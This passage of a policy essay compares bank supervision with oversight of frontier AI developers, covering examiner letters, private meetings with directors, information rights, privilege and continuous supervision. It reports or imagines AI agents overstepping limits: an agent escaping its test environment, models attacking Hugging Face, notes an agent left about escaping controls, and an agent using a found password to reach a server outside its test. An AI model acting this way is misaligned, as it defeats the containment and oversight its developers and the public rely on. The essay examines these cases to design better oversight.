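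The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, put a similar test into a binding rule jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), takes effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Examiners may issue a finding if a bank has broken a banking law, or if an imprudent practice has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to. Observations need not go to the board, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material*. The FDIC has also stopped calling its findings "Matters Requiring Board Attention".

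The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports both sides of this argument. If examiners had written fewer letters about data security, the directors might have noticed the ones about liquidity. But the new tests might also have blocked or delayed the finding that the board's oversight was weak, which examiners made before anyone could point to a large loss. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* notes that the rule's definition of financial harm covers every component of a bank's standard rating except management. Observations also have a poor record at this bank, since examiners had warned it informally about interest rates.

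A test based on probable harm would suit AI even less well. A bank examiner can estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect a bond portfolio, but nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how likely an AI agent is to escape from its test environment. A regulator who had to show a significant probability of harm might therefore have to wait until an agent had escaped. A regulator of AI developers would do better to base early findings on faults it can prove, such as a monitoring system that was switched off.

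### Does supervision make banks safer?

Failed banks give a distorted picture of supervision, because findings are confidential and outsiders usually learn the details only when something has gone badly wrong. If a letter persuades a board to sell risky assets in time, the bank doesn't collapse and there is no public review. Comparing closely supervised banks with lightly supervised ones doesn't solve this either, because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them.

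Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found a way round this in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, and they used records of how supervisors spent their time to show that the largest banks in a district received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. A bank that ranks among the largest in one district might not in another, so they could match banks that were alike in most respects but differed in local rank, and therefore in how closely supervisors watched them.

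The banks that received more attention held less risky loans. Their results were less volatile, and they suffered less in industry downturns. They also grew as fast and earned as much as the others, which suggests that the extra safety did little to reduce growth or profit.

This is better evidence than any single failure, but it measures supervisory attention as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of letters from that of examinations, meetings and requests for data. The supervisors in the study could also impose penalties, which probably made bankers more willing to listen. The study gives regulators some reason to spend time on AI developers, but little reason to expect letters alone to work.

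### Letters to AI developers

The broadest group to write to AI developers was a coalition of 42 state attorneys general. According to Lyn's (2026) summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, they wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI about chatbots that harm vulnerable users. They demanded safeguards and warned that a developer might be accountable if its chatbot encouraged someone to commit a crime. The letter was not binding, but attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, so the companies had reason to read it as a warning of lawsuits.

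In June 2026 the coalition served OpenAI with a subpoena, a demand for documents that a court can enforce. It covered subjects including advertising, health data and sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users. OpenAI said publicly that it took the concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively" with the attorneys general. That statement committed the company to very little, but the subpoena required it to produce documents or contest the demand.

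In August 2026 fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. They directed their warning to Sam Altman and wanted the company to preserve all its records of the incident (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). These included any notes that the AI agent had left for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

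These demands differed in legal force. American companies that expect a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and courts can punish those that destroy it. After this letter, it would have been hard for OpenAI to claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. The demand to stop testing was only a request. To enforce it, the attorneys general would have had to persuade a court that the tests broke the law, and they claimed only that OpenAI "may have" violated consumer-protection and privacy statutes.

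The following month, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee also wrote to Altman to ask how the company's models had breached Hugging Face's security, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Such a letter does not compel a reply, although Senate committees can issue subpoenas. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the senators or the fifteen attorneys general.

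Sending the demand for records to Altman made sense because he could order staff that same day to stop deleting files. The demand to stop testing should also have gone to the independent directors. Altman may have shown them both letters, but outsiders cannot know. Sending copies to Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's boards, and Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, would have removed that doubt. California's and Delaware's attorneys general, who sent OpenAI letters and subpoenas of their own, had more influence because they could have challenged its restructuring.

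The letter writers also had no examiners inside the company. They had to rely largely on what OpenAI and others had made public, which made it easy to get details wrong. Pennsylvania's announcement said OpenAI had "released" the model, when the company was still testing it. A director who spotted that mistake might trust the rest of the complaint less.

Publishing a regulator's letter makes a frank reply less likely. A bank can admit a fault to its supervisor in confidence, whereas anything OpenAI wrote to fifteen attorneys general could become evidence in a lawsuit. But customers and employees can read a public letter and put pressure on the company themselves, which may matter more than candour to an official with few other ways to apply pressure.

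### A letter about a containment failure

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an imaginary developer, and a regulator writes to the board's safety committee. A letter modelled on bank supervision might look like this.

| Part of the letter | Contents |
|---|---|
| Addressee | The chair of the safety committee, with copies to its other members and the chief executive |
| Finding | On 3 March an AI agent left its test environment and reached the internet. The company's monitoring software was not running on that test. |
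| Required action | Stop all tests of this kind until the software covers them. Find out which other tests have run without it since September. |
| Evidence requested | A list of those tests; the incident log from the first alert to the shutdown; every paper on containment that the committee received in the past year |
| Responsible director | The committee's chair, who must sign the reply |
| Dates | Confirm by 24 March that the tests have stopped. Send a full reply by 17 April. |
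| Verification | By 15 May an internal auditor or outside assessor checks a sample of tests, and reports to the committee and the regulator at the same time |
| If the committee does not act | The regulator's legal backstop |

The finding is deliberately limited to whether a piece of software was running. A director with no technical training can ask that question and understand the answer. The finding does not address whether the model is dangerous, which the company could dispute for months. The committee's own papers would show whether managers had told it about containment problems. If they had not, the directors would learn something important about them just by gathering the documents.

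Making the chair responsible means one director has to answer for the reply, although engineers would do the work. Stopping the tests has the earlier date because it takes only a decision, while the committee needs longer to find out what went wrong. If the regulator set a single date in April for both, the company might keep running unmonitored tests until then.

The last row is the hardest to fill in. A bank supervisor could write that it would consider enforcement. A regulator with no power over AI testing could only make requests, and could perhaps add that it would publish the finding if the committee did not respond. The directors might still agree to the requests, especially if they learned something new from the letter. But lawyers would probably draft their reply, and it would answer only the questions in the letter.

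## What are private meetings with independent directors for?

A private meeting, with no managers in the room, lets a regulator judge how well the independent directors understand the company's problems and whether they would stand up to its managers. Directors have to answer in their own words, often without knowing the questions in advance, whereas lawyers can draft a board's reply to a letter. The meeting also gives directors a chance to raise worries that they would not put in writing.

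At the bank that relied on old property valuations, the supervisor could meet the chair of the risk committee after the board had replied to the finding, and ask how the valuations came to be so old. The answer would help show whether the chair had questioned the managers about the problem, because a chair who had only signed their plan would struggle to add anything to it.

### How the meetings run

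The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree standards for banks, publishes the main international guide to contact between supervisors and boards, a set of principles called *Corporate governance* (2026). The committee wants supervisors to talk regularly with the whole board, individual directors, and senior managers, including the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit. A supervisor might meet the full board once a year and the board's chair or committee heads more often. The most important banks should expect to meet their supervisors most frequently.

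Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had a schedule for meeting the leaders of the country's two biggest banks, according to its report *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). Its procedures called for a yearly discussion with each bank's board and with the chairs of the risk and audit committees. Officials would also meet the chair of the board twice a year and the chief executive every quarter, so even on paper they planned to see the chief executive more often than the person overseeing him.

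The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than a hundred of the eurozone's largest banks. Its supervisory teams, which include staff from national regulators, talk with chairs and committee chairs and sometimes sit in on board meetings. The ECB also interviews the banks' choices for chair or chief executive to help decide whether they are fit for the job. *Supervising Corporate Governance* (2022), a guide from Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, recommends using such interviews to set expectations. The supervisor can tell a new director that it expects them to challenge the managers and will read the minutes to see whether they do.

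The Basel Committee's suggested subjects for these talks include the bank's strategy and risks, how well the board works, culture, succession and pay. Supervisors should also tell directors how their bank compares with others. This may be the most useful thing supervisors bring, because they see many banks from the inside and a director usually sees only one. For example, a supervisor could tell the risk committee's chair that every competitor revalues its property each year, which the bank's own managers may not know or may prefer not to mention.

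An AI regulator that dealt with several developers could tell directors what other developers do, even if its staff knew less about the models than the companies' researchers did. It might tell a safety committee, without naming anyone, that three other developers run monitoring software on all their tests. That would be news to directors who had heard only their own managers' view of what was practical.

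After each talk, FINMA writes to the bank with its conclusions and expectations. A written record makes later disagreement about what was said less likely. It can also make directors cautious, since managers will probably read the letter. The supervisor can keep its own note of who said what and leave the names out of the letter, although this does little to hide the identity of a chair who met the supervisor alone.

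The Basel Committee does not tell supervisors to exclude managers from these meetings, but the subjects it lists show why they might want to. With the chief executive in the room, a director is unlikely to discuss who should replace him or whether his bonus encourages recklessness. Managers also tend to take over technical discussions because they know the most. If the finance director answers every question about valuations, the supervisor hears only the finance director's view, which it could have heard in an ordinary meeting.

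The 2008 financial crisis persuaded many people that supervisors and boards should talk more. In 2013 the Group of Thirty, a think tank of senior financial figures, called for a "new paradigm of interaction" between boards and supervisors that recognised their "many shared interests", according to Central Banking's *Group of 30 calls for closer relationships between bank boards and supervisors*. Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that worked with the group on its report, argued in *A New Paradigm* that new regulations had drawn much more attention than the "softer" matters that make serious problems less likely. The group also wanted supervisors to assess banks' culture, according to the trade-press article *G-30 call for better scrutiny of bank boards*.

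Directors and supervisors both want the bank to survive. But directors also answer to shareholders, who gain when a risky loan pays off and can lose no more than they invested when it doesn't. A supervisor who relies too heavily on the idea of shared interests may be slow to notice when a director no longer shares them.

### Watching a board at work

In a private session, a supervisor hears how a director describes the board, but it has to watch the directors together to see how they behave. It might notice that the chief executive answers questions meant for others, or that nobody disagrees once the chair has given an opinion. Directors may not mention such habits in an interview because they have stopped noticing them.

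The Toronto Centre warns that if supervisors regularly attended board meetings, directors might start making their real decisions elsewhere. It recommends attending sparingly, mainly to get to know the directors and show them that the supervisor takes governance seriously. Managers also attend most board meetings, so a director with doubts about the chief executive still needs a private meeting with the supervisor to express them.

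The Dutch central bank tried to address the problem by combining observation with other evidence. Soon after the financial crisis, it set up a programme to supervise behaviour and culture at banks, insurers and pension funds, and hired organisational psychologists to run it. The psychologists read a board's papers, questioned its members in surveys and interviews, and sat in on meetings. If all the directors described lively debates but the psychologists found none in the minutes or the meetings they observed, the directors' accounts were probably too flattering. The psychologists then told the board what they had seen and discussed what it should change.

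In a 2015 book about the programme, the central bank described problems such as dominant chief executives and directors who did not challenge them. Such problems help explain why a warning to a board can have no effect. A supervisor who knows that one person dominates the meetings might write to each director separately, or ask the independent directors to discuss the warning among themselves first.

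The programme could not show that correcting these habits made banks safer. It had no control group of similar boards, and so few banks fail in a normal year that even a real improvement would be hard to detect. Many sound banks probably have dominant chief executives too. The psychologists described boards' behaviour well, but they had much less evidence about which behaviour leads banks to fail.

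### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, once Switzerland's second-largest bank, is a difficult case for people who believe in meeting directors. The Swiss regulator FINMA met the bank's directors far more often than it had planned, and the bank still had to be rescued. FINMA (2023) said the bank had lost the confidence of clients and markets through a badly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. In March 2023 clients were withdrawing money so fast that the bank faced insolvency, and the Swiss authorities backed a takeover by UBS.

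FINMA gave Credit Suisse its worst risk rating in 2020. By 2021 officials were meeting the chair of the board every month instead of twice a year. In 2022 they saw the chair, the chief executive and two other top managers several times a month, and sometimes several times a week. They also spoke frequently with the chairs of the audit, risk and pay committees. FINMA does not say whether managers sat in on its talks with directors, so the case is more useful as evidence about close contact with a board than about private meetings.

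Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and recorded 382 points on which it had to act, roughly three every two weeks. FINMA classed 113 of them as high-risk or critical. With so many points to follow, a director could easily have lost sight of the few that mattered most, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

Some of FINMA's messages did lead to changes. After losses and scandals involving two clients, the finance company Greensill and the investment firm Archegos, FINMA told the chair in a letter that it doubted the current managers could run the bank in difficult situations. By the last quarter of 2022, eleven of the thirteen members of the executive board were new. The letter probably contributed, but some of their predecessors would have lost their jobs over the scandals anyway. On a smaller matter, FINMA asked the bank to review cases in which senior people held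 more than one post, and the bank ended some of them.

New managers did not fix the bank's problems. So many people left that the board and the executive team lost experience, and for a time the chair of the audit committee also had to lead the risk committee. In 2021 FINMA told the incoming chair, António Horta-Osório, about its concerns over the bank's managers and its attitude to risk. He took them seriously, telling staff that every employee was a risk manager first and encouraging them to speak up. But he resigned after an internal investigation, and his reforms lost much of their force. A regulator that depends on one sympathetic director can lose its influence when that director leaves.

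FINMA, the bank's supervisor, also reprimanded it several times between 2014 and 2019 for providing inadequate information, and filed criminal complaints over possible false statements. Swissinfo's *Parliamentary inquiry on Credit Suisse collapse blames mismanagement* reports that the inquiry found both directors and managers reluctant to accept FINMA's interventions. They were still trying to extract concessions at the end, like "poker players", according to SwissCommunity's *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*. By then, frequent meetings may only have given them more chances to bargain.

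FINMA argues that it needed stronger powers. It could not fine the bank, and it could publicise enforcement cases only in exceptional circumstances. It also had no equivalent of Britain's Senior Managers Regime, so it had to prove in detail that a particular person was to blame for a serious breach. It could not choose the bank's strategy, because that was the board's job.

FINMA had an obvious reason to blame Credit Suisse's collapse on a lack of powers, but it already had many that no AI regulator has. It licensed the bank, could restrict its business, and raised the target for its main cushion against losses from 14.3% of risk-weighted assets to 18.2%, and later to 20%. Credit Suisse did not disclose the 20% target. FINMA now intends to order such disclosures more often because, in other countries, they add to the pressure on a bank. This lesson about disclosure may matter more for AI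 than FINMA's lack of power to impose fines, because a regulator with few formal powers can often still publish what it knows.

Credit Suisse's directors must have been fairly sure what their supervisor thought, so yet more meetings would probably have told them little new.

### Can a regulator get too close?

Officials who meet directors often may come to defer to them. Bank boards attract people with impressive careers, and the Toronto Centre describes supervisors who hesitate to question retired generals and former politicians. A director may also be able to influence whether a supervisor is promoted or gets a job in the industry. Mail & Guardian's *Closer ties needed to avoid future banking crisis* (2013) reported that the Group of Thirty, when it called for a more trusting relationship, acknowledged that bankers earned three times as much as their regulators and wanted supervisors to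 earn more. The temptation of an industry job is probably greater in AI, where a few companies compete for the same experts.

A regulator can send two officials to each meeting, at least one of them senior enough to press a former minister for an answer. Colleagues who have never met the directors can then review the officials' conclusions, as the Toronto Centre recommends for difficult judgements. Moving staff to a different company every few years would also help, though some of their knowledge of the old company would be lost. Research comparing American banks in different Federal Reserve districts is somewhat reassuring, because the banks that received more attention took less risk, the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity usually made supervisors lenient. But those supervisors also examined the banks' records, so the finding is weak evidence about officials who mostly talk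 to directors.

Directors may also withhold bad news from a regulator, because they owe loyalty to the company and an admission could help someone who later sues it. Officials can ask several people the same question separately, then compare the answers with the board's papers. This works less well when everyone has agreed on a story or nobody wrote anything down. A regulator with no right to see the minutes can only compare one person's account with another's.

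Private sessions could also undermine the chief executive, who may reasonably wonder what directors are saying about him. Fixed dates help, because if the regulator sees the safety committee's chair every March and September, nobody can read much into their meeting. This is one advantage of the semiannual meetings that OpenAI has agreed to. The regulator can also meet the chief executive separately and tell him its main concerns without repeating what any director said. Occasionally officials want a chief executive to leave, as British regulators did at Barclays in 2012. They should then tell the board so plainly and explain why, because neither the directors nor the chief executive can respond properly to a hint.

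It is harder to stop the regulator from becoming an adviser. Suppose an official tells a committee chair that the company's plan for containing AI agents looks sensible, and an agent then escapes. The company will say that the regulator approved the plan, and the official may not want to admit the mistake. FINMA gives a related reason for not wanting to approve banks' strategies: approval would create moral hazard, because a bank might take more risk if it could share the blame.

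Regulators can reduce the problem by stating the result they want and leaving the method to the company. They can also give enforcement to different staff, as FINMA does. FINMA was in close contact with Credit Suisse but still completed fourteen enforcement proceedings against the bank or its managers after 2012. Eleven of these took place in 2018 or later, when FINMA's supervision was becoming more intense. Still, it is hard to draw a firm line between questions and advice, because a chair who hears "Have you considered hiring outside assessors?" will probably hire some.

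Even experienced bank directors have found the line confusing. Tapestry Networks' *Clarifying supervisory expectations for non-executive directors and boards* (2016) describes discussions in New York and London about what supervisors wanted from boards. The supervisors acknowledged that they had contributed to the uncertainty. Directors of AI developers would have even less guidance, since they have no established supervisor and few agreed standards for judging a model's safety.

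Finally, directors may lack the technical knowledge to answer. That would itself be important for the regulator to know, because their committee is supposed to decide whether a model is safe. But many useful questions need no technical knowledge, because they are about how directors check what managers tell them. The Toronto Centre gives an example of an answer that is clearly bad even to someone who doesn't understand banking. An imaginary bank chair says that at every meeting they ask the chief executive whether there is anything to worry about, usually get a reassuring reply, and make sure the minutes record it.

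A director could also bring an internal auditor or outside assessor who understands the models and does not report to the managers. The regulator may need a similar person to tell whether technical answers from an expert such as OpenAI's Zico Kolter are complete.

### Questions for the chair of a safety committee

The Toronto Centre advises supervisors to ask open questions, which can't be answered with a number or a yes, and to vary them between companies, since directors soon learn to prepare for standard ones. An AI regulator could start with these.

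| Question | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Tell me about the last release that your committee delayed or changed. | Whether the committee uses its powers. A chair who was closely involved should remember which model it was, what was wrong and how long the delay lasted. |
| What are the three worst things that could happen in the tests the company is running now? | Whether the chair follows risks before a model is ready for release. The head of safety's answer to the same question makes a useful comparison. |
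| When did you first hear about the company's latest serious incident, and who told you? | How long bad news takes to reach the board, once the regulator compares the date with the incident log. |
| How do you know that the monitoring software covers every test? | Whether anyone independent has checked, or the chair is relying on a manager's word. |
| What has your committee asked for and not received? | Whether managers limit its staff or data. "Nothing" could mean that they are generous or that the committee asks for very little. |
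| What would make you stop a launch that the chief executive badly wanted? | Whether the committee has decided on its limits in advance or would have to work them out under pressure. |

The last question is the most important and the hardest to learn from, because people are poor judges of how they would behave in a crisis. The first is easier to learn from because it asks about something that has already happened. In a private session, a regulator could ask Kolter which models his committee formally asked OpenAI to delay, and why. It would then want to check his account against the committee's papers from those weeks.

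## What information would a regulator need, and how could it get it?

To check Kolter's account against his committee's papers, a regulator would need the right to see them. Otherwise, it would know only what OpenAI chose to tell it and could hardly ask a director about a problem that nobody outside the company had heard of. California's attorney general has already complained that OpenAI withheld information.

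The table lists the main information rights from weakest to strongest. Stronger rights give the company less control over what the regulator learns.

| Information right | What it could show about an AI developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Test results for released models, and the company's stated safety rules | The company chooses what to include |
| Periodic private reports | Results too sensitive to publish, and how staff use unreleased models | The company still writes the report, and the news may be months old |
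| Notice of incidents | An agent's escape or the theft of a model, within days | The company can't report what it hasn't noticed |
| Answers on request | Whether monitoring software covered a particular test | The regulator has to know what to ask |
| Board papers and minutes | What managers told the directors before a launch, and whether anyone objected | Minutes are often brief and carefully worded |
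| Staff interviews | Safety objections that managers overruled, and rules that people ignore | Staff may fear for their jobs, misremember or hold a grudge |
| Review by an outside expert at the company's cost | Whether safeguards work when someone tries to defeat them | A review takes months and covers one subject |
| Continuous access | Changes between reports, such as a new model already in use inside the company | It needs many skilled officials and creates security risks |

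Some AI statutes already require public reports and notice of incidents, but these depend on the company recognising a problem. A duty to report within a day of discovery would not have required OpenAI to report anything during the week it took to realise its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

The strongest rights of access do not always cover the information that would be most dangerous if it leaked. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors might see into four kinds. Organisation charts, policies and board minutes carry little security risk, since a leak would mostly embarrass the company. Written procedures and system designs are riskier because they could help an attacker get round a safeguard. Interviews and incident records can reveal which safeguards staff bypass under pressure. Technical material carries the most risk, especially a model's weights, the numbers a thief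 would need to run a copy of it.

This helps a regulator that deals with boards, because the documents it needs most are among the safest to share. But these documents record what the company intends. Gomez and colleagues argue that only interviews, incident records and similar evidence can show whether staff act on those intentions. They note that audits of Boeing's 737 MAX found written procedures that workers systematically failed to follow.

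Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot without the most sensitive material. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous uses, and produced recommendations using only documents that described the method. Apollo Research needed more access to study whether OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models would scheme (secretly pursue goals of their own). OpenAI let it read the models' internal reasoning, but limited how much it could read and for how long.

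### Checking a board paper against the logs

Suppose a developer is testing a new model. On 6 May its managers give the board's safety committee a two-page update. The regulator later compares the update with the company's records and with what staff say.

| Subject | What the update said | What the regulator found |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Staff began using the model on 28 April | Access logs show 60 engineers using it by 9 April |
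| Security review | The security team approved the model before staff used it | The team gave its approval on 27 April |
| Incidents | No serious incidents | On 16 April an agent found a password and used it to open a server outside the test. An engineer logged this as "minor". |
| Objections | Nothing | A researcher says that on 17 April she asked her manager to suspend use of the model until the review was over, and he refused |

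None of this proves that the managers lied. Whoever wrote the update may not have known that engineers had started early, and "minor" may be the right label under the company's own rules. The researcher may remember making a firmer request than she did. But the regulator can now ask the committee's chair when she learned that staff had used the model before the review, and who decides which incidents she hears about. If the chair didn't know about the early use, she will learn of it from the regulator's question, and she has the authority to act on it.

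Any one of these sources could have misled the regulator. The update is reassuring, the logs don't record objections, and managers could dismiss one unhappy researcher. Logs also miss anything that nobody set them up to record.

The regulator must also protect the researcher, because the researcher's manager could easily guess who had talked. It could interview everyone on the team, including people with nothing to report, and base its questions to the chair on the logs alone.

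### Outside experts

A regulator with too few technical staff can make the company pay for outside experts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, does this under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. If it is concerned about a firm, it can require a report from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope of the report and the firm pays for it.

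The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* counts 31 reviews commissioned that year. Twelve were about financial crime, eight about controls and risk management, and four about governance and culture. The nineteen reviews completed during the year cost an average of £2.5 million, which would hurt a small lender but is very little to a company like OpenAI.

An AI regulator with this power could commission an expert to review whether a developer's test environments would contain an agent that was trying to escape. The expert could try to break the environments, read the code and interview the engineers. The regulator would need to know only enough to set the question and understand the answer. It could also require the expert to send the report to the safety committee and the managers at the same time.

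One weakness of the British system is that the firm usually picks the expert, subject to the FCA's approval. Firms picked the expert in 26 of the 31 reviews and, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, in all eight commissioned between April and June 2026. An expert who hopes for more work from the firm has a reason to be lenient. The FCA can instead hire the expert itself, and it considers conflicts of interest when it does. An AI regulator should probably hire the expert itself more often than the FCA does, because few organisations can test frontier models and some of them already work with the developers.

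### Lawyers' advice

Some of the documents a regulator asks for may be covered by attorney-client privilege, which generally lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company can't withhold an incident log just by copying it to its general counsel. But companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating serious incidents, so the report that best explains what went wrong may be privileged.

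Handing over that report is risky for the company because voluntarily sharing a privileged document with an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. A customer who later sued could then demand the same report. In *In re Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this principle to documents shared with the government. A lawyer who worked with the heirs of Superman's creators had given documents to federal investigators looking into a crime against him. DC Comics, which was suing him in a dispute over the rights to Superman, wanted them too. He argued that a grand jury subpoena and a government letter that he said promised confidentiality preserved the privilege. The court rejected both arguments. He had asked for the subpoena himself, and it would have let him black out privileged passages.

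*Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) reports that nine other federal appeals courts had already rejected the idea that a company could share privileged documents with the government and still withhold them from others. Only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it, and the legal blog Presnell on Privileges (2013) notes that later decisions have weakened that ruling.

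Banks have special protection when they give privileged information to their regulators. Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2012) explains that many courts already preserved the privilege when a bank's regulator had compelled the disclosure. Congress reinforced this in 2006 with a statute that lets a bank give its supervisor information without losing any privilege against other people.

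When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over part of bank supervision in July 2011, the statute preserving privilege for documents shared with supervisors did not name it. Some companies feared that they would lose their privilege by cooperating. In January 2012 the bureau told them that it could compel the documents, so handing them over would not be voluntary. It then wrote a rule declaring that they kept their privilege, and defended the rule in *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012). Some companies and trade groups urged it to wait for Congress instead, and the American Bar Association questioned whether the rule would work, as Presnell on Privileges reports. Congress resolved the question that December by adding the bureau to the statute in *Public Law 112–215* (2012).

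An AI regulator would start in a weaker position than the CFPB, because the statute covers only financial supervisors. Even a developer's promise to share information may not help. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged documents to a Defense Department audit agency and argued that it had no choice. The First Circuit disagreed, because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor. A court could apply the same reasoning to privileged documents that OpenAI shared under the California memorandum, since OpenAI chose to sign it.

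Lawyers also disagree about whether bank supervisors can demand privileged documents. The CFPB cites the Federal Reserve's general counsel, who told Congress in 2012 that the agency had "complete and unfettered access" to banks' most sensitive information, including privileged material. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* adds that bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, which privilege usually prevents securities investigators and prosecutors from doing. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that supervisors can't demand privileged documents, citing Supreme Court decisions that protect privilege so that clients will be open with their lawyers. A company that expects officials to read its legal advice may ask for less of it, or get it only by phone.

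An AI regulator could avoid most of these arguments by asking for facts instead of legal advice. It could request logs, test results and board papers with the legal advice blacked out. Before a private session, it should ask the director not to repeat what the company's lawyers said, because the privilege belongs to the company and one director may have no authority to waive it. If Congress ever created an AI supervisor, it could copy the banking provision into the same law.

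### Keeping what it learns secret

Directors will be more open with a regulator that can keep what they say confidential. K&L Gates, a law firm, notes that financial institutions can benefit from a "bank examination privilege", which other companies lack. The privilege helps keep communications between a bank and its supervisor out of lawsuits. A federal appeals court explained in 1992 that bank supervision is informal and more or less continuous, and that neither side could be as frank without this protection.

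Other laws limit what officials can pass on. The Federal Reserve's *Confidential supervisory information made available to supervised financial institutions* gives the agency control over the release of such information, even to the bank it concerns. *18 USC 1906* makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal a bank's borrowers to unauthorised people. In some circumstances, *12 USC 3109* also prevents anyone from forcing a federal bank agency to disclose what a foreign supervisor has told it. An American AI regulator without a similar law might be unable to promise secrecy to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and might therefore receive less information from it.

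Public-records laws could expose some of what a regulator learns from a developer. Anyone can request a federal agency's files under the Freedom of Information Act. The act has a specific exemption for reports on the supervision of financial institutions, but none for AI developers. Its broader exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably cover training methods and unpublished test results. An official's note of a conversation with a director is harder to classify, and the agency might have to justify withholding it line by line. State attorneys general have to follow their own states' records laws, which commonly protect investigation files but may not cover records of regular meetings with a company that is not under investigation.

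Under secrecy laws, a federal employee can go to prison for leaking a trade secret, but those laws don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing one. Wills warns that supervisors' access to company information could make them a target for hackers. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had got into its officials' emails, which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. A stolen model poses a different risk from the embarrassment or bank run that a stolen bank report can cause, because it could be used by people who would remove its safeguards. The simplest precaution is for officials to examine models on the developer's own computers and take away only their conclusions.

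Securities law mostly allows listed companies to talk privately to a regulator, although they may argue otherwise. The American rule on selective disclosure, Regulation FD, restricts what companies can tell market professionals and shareholders who are likely to trade on the news. It doesn't generally cover a regulator acting in its official role. But an official who knew that Alphabet had delayed its flagship model could make money by trading on the news, and the same problem will arise at Anthropic once its shares are listed. Officials and outside experts would need strict limits on owning shares in the companies they examine.

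### Watching a developer all year

A developer can finish training a model and start using it for its own research between one quarterly report and the next. This is the main reason some people who work on AI regulation want dedicated continuous supervision, in which one team of officials follows one company all year. The team would read internal reports as they appeared, receive data from the company's monitoring systems, attend meetings, and ask for more information whenever something looked odd.

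Bank and nuclear regulators already get information by assigning staff to particular companies or sites. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had fifteen to twenty people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups, and nuclear inspectors have permanent offices at American power plants. British bank supervisors generally work from the regulator's own offices. AI supervisors could probably do the same, because most of their evidence would be digital.

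A company that knows what goes into its quarterly report can make those figures look good, but it is much harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask for anything on any day. Wills adds that supervisors could find out about new abilities a developer has not announced, and monitor how it uses its own AI tools. A dedicated team would also learn things that no report contains, such as which manager really decides when a model is ready. After a year or two, its members might understand parts of the company better than the part-time directors do.

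Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also recommend close oversight. They think nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules for frontier AI, so governments should mostly start with broad principles, for example that systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and outside parties would closely monitor how developers apply them. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

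Continuous supervision should be affordable. Teams of twenty at five developers would require a hundred officials, and the government could charge the developers for them, as financial regulators commonly do. The security risk is a more serious concern, even if officials inspect models only on the developers' premises.

Officials could also come to see things the company's way. One remedy in Wills's longer article is to examine the same subject at several companies at once. If one team checked containment at all five developers in the same month, a developer with unusually weak controls would stand out, however persuasive its managers were.

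More information would not guarantee action. Bank supervisors knew about problems at Silicon Valley Bank but were slow to respond. A developer's staff can also avoid leaving a record by talking in a corridor. Even a large team of regulators could not read everything a developer produces, so they would still rely partly on the company's own summaries.

The hardest problem is a shortage of experts, although Wills hopes the chance to make important decisions would attract some despite the lower pay. But many useful checks need little technical knowledge. For example, three careful officials with access to board papers, logs and staff could have found every discrepancy in the imaginary developer's update.

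## What happened when two attorneys general dealt with OpenAI's board?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have come closer than any other officials to supervising a frontier AI developer through its board. Both had authority over charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI, so they could try to block the restructuring the company wanted, even though neither could withdraw a licence from it. In 2025 they used that position to change the terms of the restructuring and secure regular meetings, including some with directors, but a year later California sued.

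### Authority over a charity

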